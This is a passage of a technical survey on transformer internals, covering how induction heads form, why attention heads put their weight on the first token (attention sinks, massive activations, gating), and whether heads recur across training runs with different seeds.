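Training on repeated tokens does not always produce a matching head, because position may also reveal the answer. In *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025) built a task that a model can solve either by matching tokens or by using position. Each text has ℓ random tokens, a trigger token, an answer, another ℓ random tokens and the trigger again. The model must then give the answer.

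If ℓ is 3, the second trigger is at position 9 and the answer is at position 5. A model can find the answer by looking for the token after the first trigger, as an induction head does, or by always attending from position 9 to position 5. Both methods give the right answer on every training text, but only the induction head still works if the two random stretches differ in length.

Kawata and colleagues prove that the variety of lengths in the training data determines whether a head learns to match the trigger or to link fixed positions. A gradient step adds a term for each to the query-key product. When the lengths vary, each one strengthens a different pair of positions, but they all strengthen the same trigger match. The reverse happens with previous-token heads, where the tokens vary and the distance stays the same.

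The measure of variety is a ratio. If q(ℓ) is the share of training texts with length ℓ, then

R = [largest value of q(ℓ)/ℓ] / [sum of q(ℓ)/ℓ over all lengths]

The division by ℓ arises because uniform attention at the start of training gives each token less weight in a longer text. If all the texts have the same length, R is 1. With an equal mix of lengths from 3 to 8, it is about 0.27. When R is below one threshold, the trained model works for every combination of lengths, and when R is above a second threshold of similar size, the model fails on some. Both thresholds are inversely proportional to the number of different triggers, because having more triggers splits the matching term into weaker parts.

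The proof covers a one-layer model that receives the previous token's identity as part of its input, so it does not have to learn to record it, and each matrix gets only one large training step. The researchers therefore trained a three-layer transformer in the usual way, with all its parameters changing together. Greater variety again favoured the induction head, though the change was less sharp.

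This result complicates the idea that a pattern is a fit to the data. When the lengths hardly vary, the shortcut and the induction head fit the training texts equally well, so the loss alone cannot explain why the model learns the shortcut. It does so because the shortcut gains strength faster under gradient descent. In natural text, the distance between repeats varies widely, which probably makes such shortcuts rare.

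### Training without a reward for copying

If induction heads form because they predict repeats, they should largely disappear when predicting repeats no longer lowers the loss. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested this in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They trained a model with a billion parameters on ordinary text from the Pile, but excluded from the loss every token that completed a token pair already seen in the same text, which was 31.7% of tokens.

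As a control, the researchers trained another model whose loss ignored the same number of randomly chosen tokens. They compared how well each model continued a repeated sequence of random tokens, and each model's loss on ordinary text.

| Tokens left out of the loss | Accuracy on repeated sequences, step 5,000 | Loss on ordinary text, step 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7% | 2.67 |
| Random tokens | 93.5% | 2.70 |
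| Tokens that complete a repeated pair | 13.3% | 3.76 |

In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8 at some point in training. In the model with no reward for predicting repeats, only one did, and it developed gradually. The main comparison used one seed, but two further seeds gave similar results.

This is the strongest evidence that induction heads in language models are fitted patterns. The architecture, starting weights and text stayed the same, and only the predictions that counted towards the loss changed. The control rules out the smaller number of scored tokens as the cause. *Patterning* (2026) describes a related method that gives each token its own weight in the loss. Şahin and colleagues report that this method can speed up, delay or prevent the formation of induction heads in a model with 3 million parameters.

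The intervention also penalizes copying, however. When a token repeats, the loss counts the next token only if it differs from every earlier continuation, so copying is wrong in every case that counts. Accuracy on repeated passages of natural text did fall during training. The experiment shows that induction heads depend on which predictions the loss rewards, but they would probably vanish less completely if copying were neither rewarded nor penalized. The penalty also means that the higher loss on ordinary text is not due only to the lack of induction heads.

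The model also kept some of the abilities that Olsson and colleagues associated with the onset of induction heads. On 34 tasks whose answers require more than copying, such as naming a country's capital after a few examples, it scored 19.5% on average, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. When the examples never contained the right answer, it scored 22.1%, compared with 15.1% for the ordinary model. Training favors induction heads mainly because they predict repeats in the data, and other uses of context can develop with far fewer of these heads.

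Some matching survived even in this model, partly because the loss still counted near-repeats, such as "National" with and without a space in front. When Şahin and colleagues also excluded pairs of similar tokens, the final drop in accuracy on repeated sequences, relative to the ordinary model, grew from 66% to 89%.

Some of the matching may also come from the starting weights. The researchers took the output of a layer containing previous-token heads from a partly trained model and inserted it into a model with random weights. This raised the highest prefix-matching score in the untrained model from 0.076 to 0.122. The heads that responded most were also among the strongest matching heads at the end of ordinary training, and two of them were among the top three in the model trained with no reward for predicting repeats. By chance, a few random heads are slightly better than others at using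 the record of the previous token. Models learn that record for other reasons, so weak matching can appear as a by-product without lowering the loss.

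## Why many heads attend to the first token

Previous-token heads and matching heads attend to tokens that help predict the next one. Attention sinks are harder to explain, because the opening word of a text rarely helps predict a word hundreds of positions later. Yet Barbero and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B puts almost 80% of its attention on the start token in a typical prompt.

Su and colleagues define a sink as a token that receives a large attention weight but carries little information. By this definition, sinks also occur in models without a causal mask. In BERT, an older language model that reads text in both directions, they include the markers that separate sentences. In image models, they are patches of background.

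### How to measure a sink

The usual measure comes from Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*. It averages the weight that a head gives the first token over all T positions of a text:

first-token share = (1/T) Σᵢ weight(i, 1)

A head counts as a sink head if, on average, it puts more than 0.3 of its attention on the first token. A model's sink rate is the percentage of its heads that are sink heads. In the 64-token texts that Gu and colleagues used, a head with uniform attention would put only about 0.07 there.

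The 0.3 threshold is arbitrary, and the choice of threshold affects how many heads count as sink heads. At 0.3, 99% of the heads in Llama 3 8B are sink heads. Barbero and colleagues used a threshold of 0.8 on the closely related Llama 3.1 8B and got 46%.

Attention sinks depend very little on the text's content. Gu and colleagues compared sink rates on ordinary text, random tokens and a single repeated token.

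| Model | Ordinary text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77.0% | 70.3% | 62.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 97.5% | 75.2% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 92.5% | 90.1% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.0% | 91.2% | 0% |

The zeros occur because Mistral and Llama use rotary encoding, which adds nothing to the residual stream. If every token is the same, every position averages identical values, so the first position ends up with the same residual stream as the rest. GPT-2 XL adds a different position vector at each position, which keeps the residual streams distinct.

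### Attending to a token without taking much from it

An attention score is based on the dot product of a query and a key, which equals the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. In Llama 3 8B, the first token's key is unusually short, which by itself would lower its scores. But the key points in nearly the same direction as most queries, and Gu and colleagues found that this more than makes up for its short length.

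For example, suppose queries and keys have 128 entries and one query has length 10. A first-token key of length 8 with a cosine of 0.9 to that query gives a dot product of 72 and a scaled score of 6.4. An ordinary key of length 16 with a cosine of 0.1 gives a dot product of 16 and a scaled score of 1.4. With 99 ordinary tokens whose keys match this one, the first token gets about 59% of the attention weight.

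The first token's value vector is also unusually short. If a head puts 0.9 of its weight on a value vector of length 0.1 and the rest on vectors of length 1, the weighted sum has a length of at most 0.19. The head attends strongly to the first token but adds very little to the residual stream, so a large weight on a sink is weak evidence that the token is important.

### Massive activations

In many models, a few entries of the residual stream at the first position grow to hundreds or thousands of times the typical size. Researchers call these entries massive activations. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how they arise in the Llama and Qwen model families. In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, the feed-forward part of the second layer writes them, and they stay in the residual stream until the feed-forward part of the 31st layer cancels them.

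Massive activations affect attention through normalisation. Before each layer, these models divide the vector at each position by the typical size of its entries. Suppose two different tokens have the residual streams (1000, 2, −1, 3) and (1000, −3, 1, 0). After normalisation, they become roughly (2, 0.004, −0.002, 0.006) and (2, −0.006, 0.002, 0). The two vectors are now almost identical, so a head computes nearly the same key for both. Training can adjust the head's queries to match this one key, and the match will work on any text.

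Nearly any token can become a sink when it comes first. Sun and colleagues tested every vocabulary token in the first position in seven models, and over 98% of them produced massive activations in every model. The exceptions were mostly rare characters whose vectors had hardly changed during training. Full stops and line breaks sometimes become sinks later in a text. In early layers, these tokens attend mainly to themselves, as the first token must.

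Sun and colleagues found that massive activations and attention sinks can each occur with little of the other, which is evidence against the idea that massive activations cause the sinks. They trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, changing one feature at a time.

| Change to the model or its training | Sink rate | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
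| None | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Also normalise the output of each layer's two parts | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |
| Replace normalisation with a function that limits each entry separately | 61.0% | 153 | 10.0 |
| Count only predictions after position 1,024 in the loss | 13.0% | 38,470 | 10.1 |

Massive activations are therefore one way to give the first token a distinctive key. When the design prevents them, training finds another way.

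### Why the first position

The causal mask limits the first token to attending to itself, while every later position averages several values. Averaging reduces their variance. If the values are independent and have variance 1, the uniform average of ten of them has variance 0.1, but the first token's value still has variance 1.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* that this difference starts the process. In Llama 2 7B, the first token's unusually variable output activates a few neurons with very large weights in a feed-forward layer, and these neurons then produce the massive activations.

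Two experiments support this account. In one, the researchers stopped the token at position 10 from attending to earlier tokens, and it became a new sink. In the other, they left the attention mask unchanged and multiplied the difference between that token's attention output and the average output. This also produced a sink, but multiplying the whole output by the same factor did not.

Both experiments changed models that were already trained, with the large neurons in place, so they are good evidence about what triggers the mechanism but cannot explain why it develops during training. BERT has no causal mask, so no position has to attend only to itself, yet sinks still form at other uninformative tokens. The mask therefore helps determine where a sink forms, but something else must explain why heads need one.

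### When sinks appear in training

Gu and colleagues trained small Llama-style models with about 60 million parameters (not counting the token vectors) on 5 billion tokens from the Pile. In the standard run, sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 out of 20,000. The first induction heads would appear somewhat earlier, at around step 500, according to Aoyama and colleagues' formula. By the end, 18% of heads were sink heads.

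Sinks vanished when the training set was too small, even with the same number of training steps. Further tests suggested that overfitting was not the reason. All these models had the same softmax and causal mask, so the architecture alone does not produce sinks, although the mask does give the first token a slight advantage even in an untrained head.

The optimiser's settings also matter. A lower learning rate delayed the sinks and made them less common, while batch size had no effect. Without weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, 15% of heads were sink heads. With a coefficient of 0.5, five times the standard setting, the rate rose to 41%, although the loss rose slightly, from 3.72 to 3.80. At a coefficient of 5, the model learned poorly and the sinks disappeared.

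Attention sinks formed whether models used rotary encoding, ALiBi, learned position vectors or no position encoding.

### Moving the sink

If the first token attracts attention because it contains little useful information, changing the training data should move the attention sink. Gu and colleagues tested this by replacing tokens at the start of every training text with random ones.

When they replaced only the first token, the sink stayed there and the sink rate rose from 18% to 27%. Replacing only the second token also left the sink on the first. When they replaced both, the sink moved to the second token, which became a sink in 14% of heads, while the rate for the first fell to 2%. It is unclear why the sink formed at the second token rather than the first. Putting the same token in the second or third position of every text moved the sink to that token.

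In a more revealing experiment, Gu and colleagues gave each head an extra slot to attend to, with a learned key but no corresponding token. They fixed the slot's value at either zero or a vector of a chosen length.

| Extra slot in each head | Heads with a sink on the slot | Heads with a sink on the first token | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| Learned key, value of zero | 73.3% | 0.0% | 3.72 |
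| Learned key, fixed value of length 20 | 1.5% | 25.9% | 3.71 |

A slot with a value of zero completely took over the first token's role, and four times as many heads used it. When attending to the slot added a long vector to the output, heads attended to the first token again. Adding a learned vector to each head's output, without a key to attend to, did not change the attention sinks. Sinks apparently form where attention weight has almost no effect on the output.

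### A way to do nothing

The usual explanation is that softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one at every position, even though many heads are useful only occasionally. When a head isn't useful, it can use the first token as a sink, putting its weight there because it has little effect on the head's output.

For example, one head in Gemma 7B attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and to the start token otherwise. In the text Barbero and colleagues examined, the start token had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe had the longest. The head therefore changes the residual stream a lot after an apostrophe and very little everywhere else.

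Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proves that a task of this kind requires a sink. Each sequence has a start token, ordinary tokens with random content, and one trigger token. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all the tokens so far, leaving out the start token. Everywhere else, it must output zero. If the tokens after the start are 4, 2 and then a trigger with content 6, the outputs should be 0, 0 and 4. (In the theorem, each token's content is a vector of at least two numbers.)

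Suppose a head gives substantial weight to the token 4 when it is at the token 2. The output there must be zero, and the contents are random, so other values can't be counted on to cancel the value computed from 4. That value must therefore be close to zero. But at the trigger, the same value is needed to include 4 in the average. The start token is the only one with no content to preserve, so only its value can safely be zero.

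Ran-Milo proves that a single-layer softmax model with a small enough worst-case error must put almost all its attention weight on the start token at every position except the trigger, for nearly all sequences. For models with several layers, the proof shows only that at least one layer must do this at some position. Ran-Milo also constructs a head that solves the task perfectly with no weight on the start token. This head replaces softmax with a function that sets negative scores to zero, so its weights need not sum to one.

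The proof's main strength is that it holds however the model was trained. But it covers only models made entirely of attention layers, and it requires an output of almost exactly zero. A language model also has feed-forward layers and many heads, so it could still work with a small unwanted output or cancel it later. The proof also doesn't show how many heads in a language model have a task like this one.

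Experiments on language models fill part of this gap. Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with a sigmoid, which turns each score into a weight between 0 and 1 without regard to the other scores:

weight(i, j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−score(i, j)))

If every score is −5, every sigmoid weight is about 0.007, so the head does almost nothing and needs no sink. In models with a billion parameters, replacing softmax with sigmoid cut the sink rate from 45% to 2.5%. The researchers rescaled the sigmoid weights to sum to one when measuring this rate, so that the two could be compared. The loss was 3.10 with sigmoid and 3.07 with softmax. In the 60-million-parameter models, sinks returned when the researchers also made the sigmoid weights sum to one during training.

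This is good evidence that the sum-to-one rule is a large part of the cause. Still, a language model with softmax doesn't necessarily need its sinks. Li and colleagues kept softmax but rescaled each head's weighted sum of values to a standard size before applying the output matrix. In models with 152 million parameters, this suppressed the sinks, and the average validation loss across four seeds fell from 2.78 to 2.74.

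This result partly supports the do-nothing explanation and partly challenges it. With the rescaling in place, attending to a short value vector no longer makes a head's output small, so a sink can't switch the head off. The sinks faded, as the explanation predicts. But the model then made slightly better predictions without an easy way to silence its heads, which suggests that silencing them is less useful than the explanation implies. The rescaling may have helped for other reasons, such as steadier training, and Li and colleagues have yet to test it in larger models.

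### Slowing the mixing of information

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks limit mixing, which gives a different reason why inactive heads are useful. In a simplified transformer without residual connections or nonlinear parts, repeated mixing makes the vectors at all positions grow alike at an exponential rate. A deep model that reads long texts needs some protection against this.

They support the argument with a limit on how much a small change to token i can affect position j after L layers:

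sensitivity ≤ Cᴸ × (sum, over all paths from i to j, of the product of the weights along the path)

C is a constant for the model. At each layer, a path can stay in place or move to a later position. In a model with one head per layer that always gives the first token 0.9 of its weight, a move between two other tokens has a weight of at most 0.1, and two such moves have a combined weight of at most 0.01. Sinks therefore lower the limit. The calculation treats the attention weights as fixed, but changing a token can also change where later positions attend.

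The theory predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads above the 0.8 threshold rises from 46% at 8 billion parameters to 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion. Gu and colleagues, using the 0.3 threshold, saw such a trend in only one of the five families they compared, Pythia. Several of the other models were already close to 100%, which may have hidden a trend.

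To test the effect of text length, Barbero and colleagues trained models with 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each. Models trained on 128-token texts had almost no sinks, and the sink rate generally rose with length, while the losses stayed comparable. But Sun and colleagues found that maximum text length had almost no effect in their much larger models. The sink rate was 42% with texts of up to 256 tokens, and 46% with texts of up to 1,024 or 4,096. Short texts may only delay sinks, and the small models may not have trained for long enough to develop them.

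The greater sensitivity of Gemma 7B without its start token is also weaker evidence than it seems. Barbero and colleagues trained other models on texts that all began with a start token, and found that removing the token after training raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56, which means the models were badly broken. If Gemma reacts similarly, its greater sensitivity may be one symptom of a general failure.

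Most experiments cannot separate this explanation from the previous one, since a head that does nothing also mixes nothing. The experiment with the fixed-value slot is an exception. The slot's value contains no information about the text, so attending to it should slow mixing equally well whether the value is long or zero. But heads stopped attending to the slot when its value was long, which favours the do-nothing explanation, at least in small models. A sink may still usefully limit the spread of information as a side effect.

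### Head size and nearby words

According to Sun and colleagues, how common sinks are depends largely on the length of the queries and keys and on which positions count towards the loss.

With queries and keys of 8 entries, only 4% of heads were sink heads. The rate rose steadily with length, to 28% at 32 entries and 46% at 128. Longer vectors leave more room for a key that matches most queries but does not resemble ordinary keys. They also give each head more parameters, but the sink rate still rose with length when the researchers held the total number of entries across heads constant, from 11% with 512 heads of 8 entries to 52% with 16 heads of 256.

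More surprisingly, when Sun and colleagues left the first 1,024 positions of each text out of the loss, the sink rate fell from 46% to 13%, and perplexity stayed at 10.1. When they left out the first 2,048, the sink rate fell to 1%, although perplexity rose to 10.6. They conclude that sinks serve predictions that depend on nearby words. A head that is useful only when something relevant is close can put its weight on the first token and ignore everything in between.

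This fits the do-nothing explanation well but is awkward for the mixing explanation. If sinks protected against the effects of long texts, a model trained only on predictions late in long texts should need them most. However, the standard sink rate covers the first 64 positions, where these models were not trained to make predictions. If the researchers used that range, part of the fall may reflect odd behaviour at the start of a text.

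### Gradients and the optimiser

Another group of explanations is based on how gradients flow back through the model. Each position's gradient reaches the values in proportion to its attention weights, so a sink collects gradients from the whole text. If 1,000 later positions have the same gradient and each attends to the first token with a weight of 0.5, that token's value receives 500 times the gradient it would receive if each weight were 0.001.

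In *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, Chen, Lin and Yao (2026) measured the gradient at the first token in six models and found that it was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 tokens. They propose that massive activations arise in response to these large gradients. Normalisation divides a large vector by a large number, and during backpropagation it divides the gradient by that number too. A token with massive activations therefore passes back a much smaller gradient, which keeps training stable.

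If this is right, weakening the gradients should shrink the massive activations and leave the sinks in place. The researchers multiplied each value vector by

r / (r + C)

where r is the vector's squared length and C is a learned constant. Long values hardly change, while short ones, like those of a sink, shrink further and pass back less gradient. In a model with 300 million parameters, the typical excess of the first token's gradient fell from about 40 times the average to 6. Its massive activations shrank considerably, but the sinks remained.

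In a further, more convincing control, Chen and colleagues left the values unchanged and altered only the gradients, and the massive activations still shrank. This is evidence that sinks help cause massive activations during training. Sun and colleagues describe the reverse effect, in which massive activations help a trained model form sinks. Both can be true, because a weak sink could encourage larger activations, which then make the first token's key easier to match.

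The optimiser affects how large the activations become. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) found that the activations grow to a peak, then shrink or level off. The peak was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the weight decay coefficient, so four times as much weight decay would halve the peak. With no weight decay, the activations were still growing when the experiment ended.

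The raw gradients that sustain massive activations are far too weak to offset weight decay by themselves. McClendon and colleagues found that they can under AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately, because Adam's rescaling lets a small but steady gradient have a large effect. The entries that carry the massive activations differ between random seeds, which suggests that the design gives no particular entry a special role.

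These accounts explain massive activations better than they explain sinks. The theory of Chen and colleagues assumes that sinks already exist, and Gu and colleagues found sinks even without weight decay. When Sun and colleagues removed weight decay from a larger model, its largest activation tripled to about 12,000, but the sink rate fell from 46% to 34%. The optimiser changes how common sinks are, but none of these experiments shows that it creates the need for them.

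### Gated attention and built-in sinks

If heads use sinks to do nothing, a simpler way to switch off should make sinks unnecessary. In 2025, Qiu and colleagues added a gate to each head. It multiplies every entry of the weighted sum of values by a number between 0 and 1:

output(i) = [sigmoid(xᵢW_G) ⊙ Σⱼ weight(i, j) · xⱼW_V] W_O

W_G is a learned matrix, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. When the gate is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing, no matter where it attends. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026) reports that the gate reduced the share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8% and made training more stable.

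Sun and colleagues then tested which features of the gate matter.

| Gate | Sink rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| One per entry, computed from the residual stream | 4.5% | 10.0 |
| One per head, computed from the residual stream | 6.4% | 10.1 |
| One shared by all heads, computed from the residual stream | 31.2% | 10.2 |
| One per entry, the same for every text and position | 42.2% | 10.1 |
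| Computed from position only | 41.1% | 10.1 |
| Computed from the current token only | 31.1% | 10.0 |

Sinks nearly disappear only when each head has its own gate that can respond to the context. This is the most specific support for the do-nothing explanation, because a general reduction in the heads' output would not produce this difference between kinds of gate. A head apparently needs to switch off in some contexts but not others, and a sink lets it do that when the architecture has no gate.

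The gate also affects training. Kim and colleagues trained Pythia-410M with and without a gate. Without it, the gradient at the first token's value was 25 times the average at other positions, and the largest activation was 320. With it, the gradient was 6 times the average and the largest activation was 67. The gate reduces both the head's output and the gradients that flow back through the head, so it weakens the process that Chen and colleagues describe.

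Kim and colleagues also argue that the gate selectively weakens the patterns that sinks create across positions, but their evidence depends on the choice of measure. In a model with about a billion parameters, the gate removed around 95% of the raw strength of patterns, whether or not they were closely aligned with sinks. A difference appeared only after they rescaled each feature to a standard size, when sink-aligned patterns kept 74% of their strength and the others kept 95%.

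Some released models now include such mechanisms. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next uses the gate. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, instead have a learned sink. Each head has a trained number β that competes with the scores in softmax but has no value attached:

weight(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / (exp(β) + Σₖ exp(score(i, k)))

If β is 5 and a position can attend to ten tokens, each with a score of 0, their weights add up to about 0.06, and the remaining 0.94 adds nothing to the head's output. This closely resembles the zero-value slot in Gu and colleagues' experiments. The designers build in the slot, but training determines how much each head uses it.

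### Fitted pattern or by-product

The rule for score gradients suggests how a sink could begin. Suppose a head gives three tokens equal weight. The first has a value close to zero, and the other two would each make the prediction slightly worse, so b = (0, 0.3, 0.3), with an average of 0.2. One gradient descent step of size 1 on the scores raises the first token's weight from 0.333 to 0.356, because its value harms the prediction less than the head's current average does.

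Training gives the first token a small value and a key that most queries match. These features make sense only if putting weight on that token helped the model's predictions, so the sink is more than a by-product of attending less to the other two tokens. The bystanders in the example of the misleading token were by-products in this sense, because they received the weight it lost whatever their values were. A sink has to have a small value, as the experiment with the fixed slot showed.

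Experiments that remove sinks with little or no harm to performance don't show that sinks are useless, because a gate, a sigmoid or an empty slot gives the head another way to do nothing. The loss would therefore stay about the same even if doing nothing were very valuable. The rescaling experiment by Li and colleagues is the main evidence on the other side, because it removed sinks without providing an obvious substitute.

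Attention sinks are probably fitted patterns that training produces because models with softmax attention predict better when their heads can switch off. The position of the sinks is closer to a by-product. The first token becomes the sink largely because the causal mask makes it easy to distinguish, and its content hardly matters. Massive activations also look like by-products, since models trained without them predict just as well and still form sinks.

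It is much less certain that this applies to every sink head. In Llama 3.1 405B, about 12,600 of the 16,128 heads give the start token more than 80% of their attention weight on average. Some of them may be like the apostrophe head, active only in a context that the test prompts did not contain. Others may never have developed much of a function during training, and the sink rate does not distinguish between the two.

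## Whether the same training produces the same heads

Two models trained with the same architecture and data, but different random seeds, could have the same heads in three senses. Both models might be able to do the same job, such as continuing a repeated passage, both might contain a head with the same attention pattern, or that pattern might appear in the same place in both, such as head 5 of layer 3.

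Head numbers are arbitrary, since renumbering the heads in a layer doesn't change what the model computes. If two independent training runs each produce one induction head in the same 12-head layer, the chance that both heads have the same number is 1 in 12. A head's layer is less arbitrary, because a head can read only what earlier layers have written.

These questions fall under the universality hypothesis, the idea that models trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits (groups of components that work together). Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, quotes a 2020 article by Olah and colleagues on what the hypothesis means for research. Researchers could catalogue components in something like a periodic table if the strongest form of the hypothesis is true, but would have to concentrate on a few important models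 if it is mostly false.

### The same timing, but different layers

Trott looked for previous-token heads in four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine seeds each. In every size, the highest average weight that any head gave the previous token rose sharply after about 1,000 steps, or 2 billion tokens. Larger models started slightly earlier and reached higher peaks. Seeds of the same size shared similar timing. The curves for two such seeds had an average correlation of 0.99, though any two curves that rise once at about the same time correlate strongly. Aoyama and colleagues, whose formula predicts when induction heads appear, also found that this timing varied little across three seeds in each of six settings.

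The layer varied more. Pythia-14M has six layers with four heads each, and its strongest previous-token head formed in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others (counting from one). In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) used phrases like "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb", in which the adjective settles what the noun means. In all nine seeds, attention from the noun to the adjective changed most between training steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head that attended most to the adjective was also in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest.

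This is hardly independent confirmation, because both studies used the same nine models and the adjective always came immediately before the noun. In the standard Pythia-14M model, the head that attended most to the adjective was largely a previous-token head. When the researchers changed the phrase to "friendly sort of lamb", the head attended mainly to "of".

### One head or five for the same task

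Two runs can also do a job equally well with different numbers of heads. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied ten runs of Pythia-160m that differ only in their seed, using sentences like the one about Mary and John. They took two prompts with different right answers and, at the last token of one prompt, replaced the outputs of a chosen set of heads with the same heads' outputs on the other prompt. They then checked whether the model switched to the other prompt's answer.

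All ten runs got 91–99% of the sentences right. The smallest set of heads that switched the answer more than 90% of the time had one head in two runs, two in four runs and three in three runs. In the remaining run, the smallest set the researchers found had five. The 90% cut-off exaggerates some of these differences, since it counts a set that succeeds 91% of the time but not one that succeeds 89% of the time. But the best single head switched the answer on 99.4% of prompts in one run and 23.6% in another, a difference that doesn't depend on the cut-off.

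Some sets of runs vary less. He and colleagues also tested five models with GPT-2 small's architecture and different seeds, and each needed exactly two heads. In the ten Pythia runs, their search found no set of fewer than twelve heads that was sufficient for continuing repeated sequences. The function of an induction head is evidently spread over many heads, so losing one may have little effect.

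Chance can affect the mechanism as well as the number of heads. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) describes a three-layer transformer with room for three competing induction circuits. The study compared several thousand seeds to see how the winning circuit depends on the starting weights.

### Comparing patterns between runs

The largest direct comparison of attention patterns is *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, by Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026). They trained 26 model configurations that varied in depth, heads per layer, optimiser and whether they had feed-forward layers. They trained the two-, four- and eight-layer configurations 50 times each, and two GPT-2 small configurations five times each.

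To measure how well a head recurs, they ran 100 prompts through two models and treated each attention pattern as one long list of numbers. They then computed the cosine similarity between the head's pattern and that of every head in the same layer of the other model, averaged over the prompts and kept the best match:

match(h, run n) = max over heads g of [average over prompts of cos(A_h, A_g)]

Here A_h and A_g are the two heads' attention patterns on the same prompt. The stability of head h is its average match over all the other runs.

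In a model with eight layers of eight heads, average stability fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth, then recovered towards the end. The dip was larger in deeper models. When Bali and colleagues allowed matches from any layer, scores rose only slightly, and most of the best matches still came from the same layer or a neighbouring one. A head's approximate depth is therefore fairly consistent across training runs.

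A high best-match score can hide differences between runs. Several heads may match the same partner, so a run with three previous-token heads and a run with one can look identical. Attention sinks also inflate the similarity. Suppose two heads both put 0.8 of their weight on the first token, and one puts the remaining 0.2 on the previous token while the other puts it on an earlier copy of the current token. Their cosine similarity is 0.64/0.68, or 0.94, although they share only the sink.

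The causal mask has a similar effect on short texts. A head that attends only to the current token and a head that attends only to the previous one have the same attention pattern at the first position, because the first token can attend only to itself. That gives them a similarity of 0.2 on a text of five tokens and 0.02 on a text of 50. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 words, and this effect may explain part of the fall.

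The dip in the middle layers may also reflect greater variety among the heads there. Within a single model, heads in the same layer were most alike in the early and late layers and most distinct in the middle. A close match between runs is easier to find in a layer where all the heads look alike. A comparison with randomly chosen heads from the same layer would show how much of the dip is due to this variety and how much to chance differences between runs.

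Finally, the measure does not sort heads by type. An induction head shows its pattern only when something repeats, and the instructions for writing the 100 prompts did not require repetition. The scores are therefore weak evidence about whether induction heads in particular recur.

### Weight decay makes heads more reproducible

Bali and colleagues trained half of their configurations with Adam and no weight decay, and the other half with AdamW and a weight decay coefficient of 0.1. Weight decay made heads clearly more stable in the eight-layer models, in GPT-2 small and in all the models without feed-forward layers. It helped little in the two- and four-layer models with feed-forward layers. Perplexity was nearly the same with and without weight decay.

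The GPT-2 small result is less clear than the others because those runs also differed in learning rate (0.0001 with AdamW and 0.00005 with Adam). In the smaller models, the learning rate was the same for both optimizers.

A likely reason for the effect is that weight decay erases the starting weights. At these settings, each step shrinks every weight by one part in 100,000. The smaller models trained for between 300,000 and 400,000 steps. Over that many steps, decay would shrink any part of the starting weights that the loss does not maintain to between 2% and 5% of its original size, whereas without decay that part would stay at full size.

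Bali and colleagues give a related explanation, that unchecked growth of the weights makes heads unstable. They found that layers with larger query matrices tended to have less stable heads. The correlation between query matrix size and head stability was negative in all 18 configurations with four or more layers, ranging from −0.03 to −0.96. In the two-layer models, the correlation is meaningless because it is calculated from only two points and so is always 1 or −1.

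### Starting from the same weights

If random starting weights decide which head acquires a pattern, two runs that share those weights should more often develop it in the same head. Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Survives the Reset*, using a model with 127 million parameters and 144 heads. They began three runs with identical attention and feed-forward layers, but gave each run new token vectors, a new data order and a new vocabulary.

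They then repeated the experiment with attention and feed-forward layers from models already trained on something else. In the table, a head counts as an induction head if its prefix-matching score exceeds 0.3. The overlap is the number of induction heads that two runs share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of the two, averaged over pairs of runs.

| Origin of the shared layers | Induction heads common to all three runs | Different induction heads across the runs | Overlap |
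|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 12 | 0.00 |
| Training on sequences of brackets | 0 | 19 | 0.03 |
| Training on part-of-speech tags | 4 | 5 | 0.87 |
| Training on English | 3 | 4 | 0.83 |

With random shared layers, the three runs had no previous-token head in common either. Fittschen and colleagues conclude that neither the architecture nor the initialisation determines where the heads form. This conclusion is too strong, because token vectors are part of the initialisation and differed between runs. The experiments of Şahin and colleagues suggest that a few untrained heads are slightly better at matching by chance and tend to keep that advantage. An untrained head can compare tokens only through their vectors, so changing the vectors may change which heads have the advantage.

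Once induction heads exist, they tend to stay where they are. Training on English or on part-of-speech tags had produced induction heads that survived even when Fittschen and colleagues replaced every token vector. Training on brackets had not produced any, and later runs formed them in different places each time. The researchers also wrote an induction circuit by hand into an otherwise random model, and induction heads formed in the places they had chosen during further training.

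Where the heads form seems to make little difference to the finished model. Compared with a random start, starting from English-trained layers lowered perplexity by 45% after 10 million words of further training, but by only about 1% after 300 million. By then, a model with a random start had formed its own induction heads.

### Induction heads come early and sinks spread later

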